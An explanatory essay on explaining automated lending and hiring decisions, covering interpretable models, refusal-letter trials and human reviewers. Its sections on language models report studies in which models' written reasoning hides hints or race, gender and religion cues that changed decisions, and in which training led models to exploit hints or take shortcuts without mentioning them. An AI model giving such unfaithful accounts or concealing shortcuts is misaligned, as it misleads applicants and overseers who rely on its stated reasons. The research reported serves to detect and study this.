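Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, in *InterpretML* (2019), tested one such model, the explainable boosting machine, which can also include a few combinations of two features. They used census records to predict who had a high income. Their model gave a randomly chosen person with a high income a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one 92.8% of the time. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, did so 92.7% of the time, and a plain weighted sum like our lender's did so 90.7% of the time. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*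 (2025), by Sven Kruschel and colleagues, compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The census result also shows that a model can be too simple. The weighted sum was about two percentage points less accurate than the other two, so a lender that insisted on a formula short enough to print in a letter might make less accurate predictions.

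TabPFN, a large neural network that its developers trained on millions of artificial tables, is stronger evidence against the claim that opaque models have nothing to add on tabular data. Nobody can follow its calculation by hand. Noah Hollmann and colleagues, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), tested it on datasets of up to 10,000 records. In 2.8 seconds, it classified records better than a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. Most of those rivals were also complex, so the result doesn't directly measure the gap between TabPFN and a good additive model.

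Even a small difference in accuracy between an opaque model and a transparent one can matter to a large lender. If the opaque model makes the right decision for an extra 0.5% of applicants, 500 more people in every 100,000 are judged correctly. Whether that justifies giving up a calculation that staff and applicants can check is a question of values, but the lender can measure the difference by training both kinds of model on its own records. Because the difference is often small, a lender that chooses the opaque model should have to show what it gains.

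Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between the two. Many now use language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing and can read documents that a decision tree cannot, such as reference letters. Leonelli proposes using the language model to extract facts from documents and a transparent probability model to reason from those facts. Our lender might use a language model to read payslips and bank statements but still calculate the score with the formula, so applicants could check the calculation as before. The risk of error would move to the extraction step, where misreading a payslip could lower an applicant's recorded income. Leonelli describes this translation from text to data as the least certain part of the design.

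### Testing the reasons that language models write

An organisation can also let a language model make the whole decision and ask it to write out its reasoning. This "chain of thought" may not describe what produced the decision, even though it is in plain English and often sounds sensible. The Dutch regulator's draft guidelines do not count a language model's account of its own output as an explanation, and experiments further support that position.

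The tester usually adds a cue to the model's input. Suppose a language model approves a loan application. The tester runs the same application again with an added line stating that a senior colleague thinks the lender should refuse it. If the model now refuses, the line probably caused the change. The tester then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the colleague or gives only other reasons, such as the applicant's credit use. The faithfulness rate is the share of changed decisions in which the reasoning mentions the cue.

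Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using multiple-choice exam questions with hints towards particular answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure below 20% for the same study.

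Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, the newest from early 2026. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had given it in an earlier conversation. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

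This looks like an improvement on 2025, but Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's and therefore probably easier to mention. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that an update to the model or a looser definition of acknowledgement may also have contributed. None of the 12 models is among the strongest proprietary models of December 2026, whose rates could be quite different.

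The choice of judge also makes a large difference to the measured rate of acknowledgement. Young had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure first searched the text for certain phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement. For the professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9% with the language model and 97.3% with the second procedure, on the same answers. Much of the reasoning apparently referred to the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. Similarly, a credit file might contain the sentence "the applicant's postcode is noted" without disclosing that the postcode decided the case.

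Another result from Young matters more for letters to customers, because many models write their reasoning in a separate passage before the final answer, and an organisation might send only the answer. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, which are artificial. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, such as whether one city is larger than another and whether it is smaller, and supports each answer with a different argument.

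### Bias that the written reasons leave out

In decisions about people, the cue can be something that should not matter. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés and changed only the names and other signs of race or gender. They asked the models to decide whom to interview and instructed them not to discriminate.

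The instructions worked in a simple version of the task. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Asking for written reasoning removed the racial gap in three leading models, but the gap returned when the researchers asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

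Keyword searches and a review by another language model found no mention of race or gender in the justifications. Karvonen and Marks then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and again the written reasoning never referred to either. They suspect that screening a résumé is too easy a task for the reasoning to reveal much. Written steps are more likely to reflect how a model reached its answer when it needs them to solve the problem, but a model can easily produce a plausible reason for rejecting a candidate after making the decision.

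Karvonen and Marks chose the features to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that step as well, for hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model reads a sample of applications and suggests what might influence the decisions. The program then creates two versions of each application, one with the suggested factor and one without, and runs the model under test on both. Let $D^+$ be the set of applications that the model approves only with the factor, and $D^-$ the set that it approves only without it. With $n$ applications in total, the size of the effect is

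$$\Delta = \frac{|D^+| - |D^-|}{n}$$

The program reports a factor if the difference is too large to be chance and the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model's reasoning described the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in the refusal, but as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model favoured members of minority religions by 3.7 percentage points, or about 93 approvals. Five of the seven models tested favoured women in loan decisions, by between 1.5 and 2.8 points. Two of Google's Gemma models approved applications written in a formal tone more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

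To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases. The program found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told not to mention in its reasoning, and correctly did not flag any of the 40 that the reasoning stated openly. It can still miss factors that nobody thinks to suggest. A rewritten application may also differ in more ways than intended, and the researchers' quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors partly for this reason. They add that a factor the reasoning doesn't mention isn't always improper.

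An applicant given either of those explanations about debt and income would have had no reason to suspect that religion affected the decision. The tests found the effect only by comparing two versions of the same application. This is a serious objection to using a language model's stated reasons in a refusal letter, even if they sound reasonable.

### Training that changes only the explanation

Evidence suggests that training models to write better reasons can make this problem worse. Young reports that when Anthropic experimentally rewarded models for answers that exploited a hint, the models learned to use the hint but mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. The training rewarded the answer whether or not the reasoning was honest.

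*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related case, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

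A lender could easily make the same mistake. If its staff noticed that the model's reasoning mentioned nationality and trained it not to, nationality might still affect the decisions, and the lender would have lost its best warning sign.

### Looking inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also worked on the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for texts about people of different races or genders, and the difference gave them a direction $u$ that represents, say, race. They then adjusted every list of activations $v$ by the formula

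$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u$$

where $\langle v, u \rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along the direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about White candidates average 3 on this measure and texts about Black candidates average 1, the formula sets every value to 2. The rest of the calculation then has much less information about race to work with.

Editing the four open models reduced the gaps in interview rates that Karvonen and Marks measured to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also worked when a résumé indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni group, although the researchers had derived the direction from different texts. This is good evidence that the models' representations of race caused the gaps, which reading the models' reasoning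 had not revealed.

Other researchers use internal methods to check the written reasoning, either by looking for its content in the model's activations or by removing the knowledge behind one step to see whether the answer changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the standards of faithfulness in these studies are still tied to particular tasks, so a method that works in one setting may not work in another. Internal methods also require access to the model's weights, which a lender that rents a proprietary model over the internet usually doesn't have. Removing knowledge this way eliminates one influence that somebody thought to look for, but it doesn't list the reasons that remain, so it can't supply the text of a refusal letter.

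### From the laboratory to a lender's own system

The hiring results suggest that a test in one setting may reveal little about another. The same models with the same instructions looked fair until the researchers added a company description, and the simulation still left out much of real hiring, such as detailed job descriptions. Arcuschin and colleagues used artificial loan applications, and Young used exam questions, which have correct answers, unlike loan decisions. These tests therefore can't provide an error rate for the explanations that any bank or employer sends out today. An organisation's own instructions, documents and model version could produce larger gaps between the explanations and the real causes, or none.

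But the same methods work outside the laboratory. Our lender could take 1,000 past applications, change only the names, and run both versions through the exact system its staff use. If 40 decisions changed and the written reasons never mentioned the names, the lender would have found a fault that it could not have found by reading its refusal letters. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

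## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Even when an explanation describes a model accurately, its reader may be unable to tell that a decision is wrong. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 8,860 UK adults read letters about credit decisions and tried to identify which decisions were mistaken. Four of the six researchers worked for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain.

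### How the FCA trial worked

Each participant judged five credit card applications. For each one, they read the applicant's profile, imagined being that person and assumed the profile was true. Then they read a letter giving the lender's decision and chose whether to accept or challenge it. They knew the lender's algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for every correct answer.

The researchers invented the applicants. The decisions came from a small decision tree trained on real credit files to predict a missed payment within 12 months. Of the five decisions, one was a correct approval, one was a correct refusal, and three were refusals with planted errors.

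In the first of these, the letter listed a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In the second, the tree relied too heavily on one fact. It refused someone over a single debt collection account and gave no weight to an income of £180,000. In the third, the tree did not use a relevant fact, the applicant's income of £280,000. That applicant had one late payment and was using 80% of a £2,000 credit limit.

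The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of letter:

- a plain list of the six pieces of data the lender held, with their sources and the average for past applicants, and a warning that the algorithm did not always use all of them
- a list of only the facts the algorithm had used, with the importance of each and whether it had helped or hurt the application
- a combination, which added sources and averages to the second list
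- the same combination plus the algorithm's rule, for example that it rejects anyone with more than 0.5 recent debt collection accounts

### What participants caught and missed

The first column of figures gives the result for the plain list. The others give the difference from it in percentage points.

| | Plain list of data | Facts used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
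| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Caught the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Caught the overreliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Caught the failure to consider income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

With every kind of letter, more than 90% of participants accepted the two correct decisions. But the letters that described the algorithm's reasoning made people less likely to notice when that reasoning was bad. Among those who saw the rule, only 31% challenged the refusal of the applicant earning £280,000.

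The overall figure of 82% is only slightly higher than the 80% (four of the five decisions) that a participant would have scored by challenging every refusal without reading further. Challenging every refusal would work badly with a real lender whose refusals are mostly sound, so the results for individual errors are more useful than the average. The one correct refusal was an easy case, since the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of her limit. The trial therefore can't show whether a plain list would lead people to challenge sound refusals in closer cases.

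It is also debatable whether the lender was wrong to refuse the two high earners. The researchers classed these refusals as errors using their own predictions, and nobody observed whether such people repaid. A participant could reasonably have thought someone using 80% of her credit limit was a poor risk, whatever she earned.

The letters warned that the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason, so it matters whether participants knew what was wrong. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how many of those who challenged a decision picked the right reason from a set of options. For the neglected income, 61% of challengers with the plain list picked it, compared with 41% to 45% with the other letters. Multiplying these figures by the detection rates gives the share of all participants who both challenged the refusal and picked the right reason,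 which was about 31% with the plain list and 14% to 16% with the other letters.

When the error was wrong data, the order was reversed. By the same calculation, about 64% of participants caught and correctly identified the error with the plain list, compared with 73% to 76% with the other letters. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's debt might therefore do slightly better with a letter that lists only the facts that affected the decision.

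### Why more detail might hide a fault

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that a simple error is easier to spot when there is less to read. The false debt collection account was one of six entries in the plain list and the only entry in the other letters. They connect this with *Manipulating and measuring model interpretability* (2021), in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that more information could make it harder for people to detect a model's mistakes. But the amount of information can't explain the results for the other two errors, which participants caught most often with the longest list of data.

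The second hypothesis is that people who see the algorithm's reasoning check whether the lender followed it, but not whether it makes sense. Our applicant might check the sum in her letter, find it correct, and never ask why the formula ignores her £20,000 in savings.

Another difference between the letters in the FCA annex probably explains part of the gap. Only the plain list repeated the two high incomes, and it printed them beside the average of £43,166. Everyone had seen the income in the profile, but readers of the other letters had to make the comparison without this prompt. This can't explain all of the gap, because the third and fourth letters contained the same facts and differed only in the rule. Adding the rule cut detection of the overreliance from 71% to 59%, and of the neglected income from 36% to 31%. This comparison is the trial's best evidence that disclosing a model's logic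 can itself discourage people from objecting.

Belton and colleagues stress that they did not design the trial to establish causes. It covered one financial product, a few scenarios and a much simpler algorithm than many lenders use, and it presented everything in tables, although firms often use charts. The plain list worked better than the alternatives for two kinds of error, but every group received an explanation, so the trial does not show whether the list worked better than a refusal with no explanation.

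### Feeling informed and being able to object

Of the four letters in the trial, the one with the rule scored highest when readers were asked whether they had enough information, at 78%, and lowest on correct judgements, at 75%. A lender that chose among the letters by asking that question would have picked this one. The trial contradicts the assumption that people who feel better informed are better able to object, which is why organisations often ask customers whether a letter was clear and helpful.

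The results compare groups, so they don't show that the most confident individuals were the ones who missed the errors. The confidence question was also about how people would feel disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong. Someone can be willing to argue with a lender but fail to notice an error in the lender's decision.

Participants who felt better informed had learned more about recourse. When the researchers asked which change would be most likely to get a refused applicant accepted, 67% of those with the plain list answered correctly, compared with 83% to 85% of the others. But the letters that improved these answers also made people worse at contesting faulty reasoning. A lender would not detect this problem if it tested its letters only by asking readers what they should do next.

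The rule also seems to have misled people about who made the decision. All the letters said that the algorithm only helped staff to find risky applications. When asked how the lender used the algorithm, 46% of participants with the plain list chose the right answer, compared with 34% of those who saw the rule. This may be because the rule ended with an instruction to reject the application. A customer who makes this mistake may misjudge her legal rights, since some apply only to fully automated decisions.

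People can undervalue explanations as well as overvalue them. *Preference for Explainable AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes an experiment in which participants undervalued explanations even when these made their decisions more accurate.

Ratings of fairness have a similar weakness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of five styles of written explanation. The explanations generally improved understanding, but people's sense of fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style. Belton and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which the type of explanation affected perceptions of justice less than the situation did, but also an experiment with 160 people in which the type did affect perceived fairness.

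Even a reliable measure of perceived fairness would not show whether people could contest a decision. Our applicant might rate her letter as very fair because she assumes the missed payment is hers.

### What legal experts made of standard explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in data protection law to judge explanations against the GDPR. Nine completed a questionnaire as if they were a bank's legal adviser, and the researchers also held six interviews. The experts considered two credit applications that a model had refused, one correctly and one mistakenly. They saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three kinds of explanation for the individual case: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals, or a pair of rules giving the reason for the refusal and a way to get approval.

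Most experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One interviewee had difficulty despite having "read a paper or two", and several experts asked for plain text instead of charts. The chart of the whole model did worst, because it contained nothing about the customer. The experts were evenly divided on whether the SHAP chart for the individual case would help a customer contest the decision. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would, and one expert pointed out that counterfactuals let a customer check whether the bank had entered her data correctly. But the experts generally thought that neither the SHAP charts nor the counterfactuals would let anyone verify that the decision was lawful and fair.

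Nine people are too few to represent their profession, and their views on what an average customer would understand are predictions. Their answers barely changed between the correct refusal and the mistaken one, and one of them said that what mattered was how the model worked. This is useful to anyone drafting a refusal letter, because a bank doesn't know which of its refusals are mistaken and has to write every letter as if the decision might be wrong.

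Some experts also wanted more detail, such as the training data, the final score and the weight of each feature. In the FCA trial, however, details of the algorithm's reasoning made people less critical. These findings seem to conflict, but a lawyer preparing a challenge can use the weights, while an applicant first has to notice that something is wrong. The Dutch regulator's suggestion of a short overview with links to more detail might suit both lawyers and applicants, though neither study tested it.

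Counterfactuals in particular need testing. Huang and Grote describe them as the standard way in machine learning research to help affected people understand decisions, yet none of the four FCA letters contained one. State and colleagues cite a 2021 survey which found that researchers had tested only 21% of counterfactual methods on people.

### How much an explanation could have helped

A letter may fail to help its readers because it is poorly worded or because it contains nothing that could have helped them. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose telling these cases apart by calculating the best result that anyone could achieve.

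Let $s$ be the truth that matters, such as whether a refusal is wrong, and let $a$ be the applicant's choice to accept or challenge it. A function $u(a,s)$ scores the choice, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who knows only how common wrong refusals are can do no better than make the same choice every time, with an average score of $R_\varnothing$. An ideal reasoner who also sees all the information $x$ about each case, and knows exactly what it implies, scores $R_X$:

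$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)], \qquad R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid x]\Bigr]$$

The difference, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, is the most that using the information could add.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 refusals are wrong. Accepting them all gives the right answer in 80 cases. Suppose an ideal reasoner with the lender's files and the applicants' own records could identify 15 of the 20 errors with no false alarms. That reasoner would be right in 95 cases, so the most anyone could gain is 15. If applicants who receive a bare refusal already catch five of the errors, a letter explaining the decision could add at most 10. If they catch nine with the letter, it has added four of a possible 10, so better wording might help. No letter based on this information could expose the five errors that the ideal reasoner would miss, so the lender has to find those some other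 way.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the features and the model's output, because the explanation is calculated from only those two things. Explanations such as SHAP values are useful only because real people can't work everything out from the data.

But the proof assumes that the reader has the data, and a refused applicant usually hasn't seen the lender's file. Even an ideal reasoner in her position would need to be told about "one missed payment". Showing people their data may therefore help them more than any analysis of it. The FCA results fit this, since all four letters disclosed the false debt collection account and at least 92% of participants caught it with each letter.

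Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments, in which people judged texts rather than decisions about themselves. In one, participants tried to identify fake hotel reviews and did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that LIME considered important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by seven, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with the model. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Most of those explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already captured. The researchers could have calculated this before recruiting participants.

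### Testing letters before and after sending them

A lender can run a smaller version of the FCA trial on its own draft refusal letters. It could recruit people who resemble its customers and give them letters with planted errors, such as a stranger's missed payment or savings that the formula ignores. It should also include sound refusals, some of them close to the threshold, because a letter that makes people challenge everything doesn't help them. One group should get a refusal with no explanation, which the FCA trial lacked. The main results should be how many errors people catch for the right reason and how many sound decisions they challenge. If two letters do equally well, the lender can use satisfaction to choose between them.

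Researchers can also find out what a letter adds by asking the same people twice. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, had 179 participants judge loan applications before and after seeing an explanation, and recorded correct decisions separately from confidence. They told some participants that the model was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate. Both the stated accuracy and the style of explanation significantly affected participants' decisions. A lender comparing drafts of a letter should therefore keep any statement about its model's accuracy the same in every draft.

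Belton and colleagues say that FCA rules already require firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes for consumers. A firm may still prefer to measure how satisfied consumers are. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that organisations often have little incentive to give people evidence they could use to challenge the organisations' decisions.

None of these experiments followed people who had received a real decision about themselves. *Preference for Explainable AI* involved real loans of $10,000, but its participants played the loan officers. The court cases that Stewart examined did concern real decisions, but the claimants' evidence was not randomly assigned. Real applicants have more reason to read carefully than paid survey participants, and they know their own finances. They may also be upset or short of time, and challenging a lender takes more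 effort than answering a survey question.

A lender could fill this gap at little cost, because it has to write to refused applicants anyway. It could randomly send each of them one of two letters that both meet its legal duties. Suppose that 10,000 people receive each version, and that wrong entries in their data caused about 200 refusals in each group. The lender wouldn't know which ones, but random assignment makes the groups similar, so it could compare the number of errors that applicants report and staff confirm. If one version leads to 60 corrections and the other to 90, the second is probably better. This method would work well for wrong data, which staff can check against records, but less well for a bad formula, because the lender would have to admit that the formula was wrong before it could count a complaint as justified.

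## Experiments with people who review a model's decisions

Many organisations have a member of staff check a model's decisions, partly because some legal duties apply only when software decides alone. This check, called human oversight, depends on the reviewer having the information, time and authority to change the result. Experiments can measure how many of the model's errors reviewers correct and how many new errors they introduce.

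### How many errors are left after review

Suppose our lender's model refuses 1,000 applicants and 200 of those refusals are wrong. A caseworker reviews them all. She reverses 30% of the wrong refusals, which is 60 people, and 5% of the 800 sound ones, which is 40. If $N$ is the number of refusals, $e$ the share that are wrong and $c$ the share of wrong ones that she catches, the number of wrong refusals left is

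$$N e (1-c) = 1{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 = 140$$

The lender still refuses 900 people, about 16% of them wrongly, compared with 20% before the review. It has also approved 40 loans it should have refused.

The caseworker overrode the model in 10% of cases. A colleague who reversed 100 of the 1,000 refusals at random would have the same override rate but would correct only about 20 errors. About 180 of the remaining 900 refusals would be wrong, which is still 20%. A lender can't tell from the number of overrides whether its reviewers are good at spotting wrong refusals.

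Reviewers also cannot detect some errors from the information they are given. Suppose half of the 200 wrong refusals happened because another person's missed payment was recorded on the applicant's credit report. If the caseworker sees nothing but that report, she can catch those errors only by luck.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory model (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To simulate work, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate borrowing, they received a loan of 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

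The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly.

Next, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 of the professionals received no advice, 474 received advice from a fair model and 477 received advice from a generic one. The advice consisted of an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, based on LIME. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

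Even when the advice strongly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They didn't follow the fair model more often than the generic one or rate it as fairer. How much they said they relied on the advice was unrelated to how much they followed it.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full report on the experiment, calculated what participants would have achieved by always following the advice:

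| | No advice | Generic model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| If bankers had followed all the advice | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Average sums completed by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| If recruiters had followed all the advice | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Participants without advice did no better than random choice, and receiving advice did not improve results. The benefit of following the models may be overstated because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people and had no separate test set.

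Participants mostly ignored the biased model's advice, but it still shifted some of their choices in the model's direction. Without advice, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The generic model also made participants less likely to choose Italians. To cancel out the model's bias, participants would have had to reject its biased recommendations more often than its sound ones.

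The fair model didn't remove the reviewers' own biases. German participants still disfavoured Italian applicants, although the fair model ignored nationality. People who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain gender or nationality were more likely to choose applicants who matched that preference, and this link was about as strong with advice as without.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override a model, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

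The experiment's biggest limitation is that reviewers had only the model's input data, whereas a real recruiter can read a reference or call a former employer. The tasks were also artificial, and participants earned only a few euros.

Reviewers sometimes follow advice more often than this. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a hiring experiment in which people selected a severely biased model's preferred candidates roughly 90% of the time. All the candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little other basis for choosing. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the applicants differed in income, education and other ways that participants cared about, which may explain part of the gap between 55% and 90%.

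*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, summarises an experiment that Ben Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019. People who saw an algorithm's recommendations about criminal defendants made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but they were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. The recommendations also had a racially unequal effect on high-risk defendants.

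### Whether experts change their decision when the score changes

Equally good models can disagree about the same person, so reviewers who defer to the score they see would let arbitrary choices made in training affect their decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university.

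The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. Both models scored applicants from 1 to 10 and were about equally accurate, but they gave 73.2% of applicants different scores. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Neither model was clearly better, so the researchers were not knowingly giving anyone an inferior score.

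Where the scores differed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference is 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Seeing the higher score also had no clear effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, and the effect didn't consistently grow as the models disagreed more.

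Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. Since officers admit only 4% of these applicants, a one-point effect would still mean that a luckier score raised someone's chance of admission by about a quarter. Strong deference is therefore unlikely, but the experiment does not rule out a moderate effect.

It also doesn't show that the officers corrected errors. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer to check against. The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

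The university's process also encouraged officers to judge independently of the score. They had recommendation letters and school reports that the models lacked, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where they should focus, with no cut-off. A caseworker who sees "330: refuse" at the top of a file has much less encouragement to judge independently.

### Telling reviewers about a model's bias

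Explanations of a model's bias might help reviewers to resist it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans without special expertise, half of them Black and half White. Participants read profiles based on real criminal records and decided whether to grant parole. They did this without advice, with a recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart describing the model's racial bias.

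The researchers created the advice and the charts themselves, without a real model. They made half of the recommendations wrong and generated the charts from random numbers. They also balanced the profiles so that half of the candidates in each group had reoffended.

| | No advice | Advice | Advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
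| Average gap in accuracy between Black and White candidates, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap that luck alone would produce | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues interpret the shrinking gap as a reduction in bias, but it may instead reflect luck, which produces smaller gaps when people make more decisions. Someone who treats both groups alike and is right 60% of the time might still get two of four candidates right in one group and three of four in the other, a gap of 25 points. The last row, which is a calculation and not a result from the study, shows that the average gap from luck for such a person is 27 points with four candidates per group, 19 with eight and 14 with sixteen. The reported gaps are close to these figures or below them. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that the differing numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but the study still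 provides little evidence that the charts made people fairer. Giving every participant the same number of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem.

A second result has a similar weakness. The average share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% without advice to 63% with the chart. But the 45% is an average of each person's percentage, and some of those percentages may rest on only one or two refusals. Half the candidates had reoffended, so people who judge 60% of all candidates correctly must be correct in more than half of their refusals taken together.

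The results on deference to the advice are clearer. The advice was right exactly half the time, so someone who ignored it would agree with it in about 50% of cases. Participants agreed with it in 58.9% of cases, as would be expected if they had copied it in about one case in six and ignored it in the rest. Agreement was 56.6% with the chart, but the difference could be due to chance. The chart also made the software harder to use, and only about 60% of answers correctly identified which group the bias harmed.

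### Why reviewers miss errors

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive deference to a machine. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that it takes two forms. A reviewer may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Studies have found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. If our caseworker sees the score of 330 first, she may read the rest of the file as an explanation of why it is low.

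Reviewers can also agree selectively, accepting advice that fits what they already believe and rejecting the rest. *'Automation Bias' and 'Selective Adherence' to Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) treats this as a separate risk for public bodies. In the clearest example, a Kentucky reform gave judges a default bail decision based on a risk score. According to research summarised by Lee and colleagues, judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable White ones. The Joint Research Centre's evidence is mixed. The generic model influenced male reviewers more than female reviewers to favour men. For nationality, the full report describes the effect in one place as stronger among Italians and in another as stronger among Germans.

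Time pressure can lead reviewers to start from the model's score and adjust too little. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people did this, but found no sign of it among admissions officers, who were also busy. A reviewer who has agreed with 500 sound refusals may also stop looking for wrong ones, and if the model is good, she gets little practice at spotting errors.

Lack of information is probably the hardest problem to fix with training. A caseworker who sees only income, missed payments and credit use can only disagree with a well-built formula about how to weigh them. She can help much more if she also knows that an applicant has £20,000 in savings or has disputed a debt.

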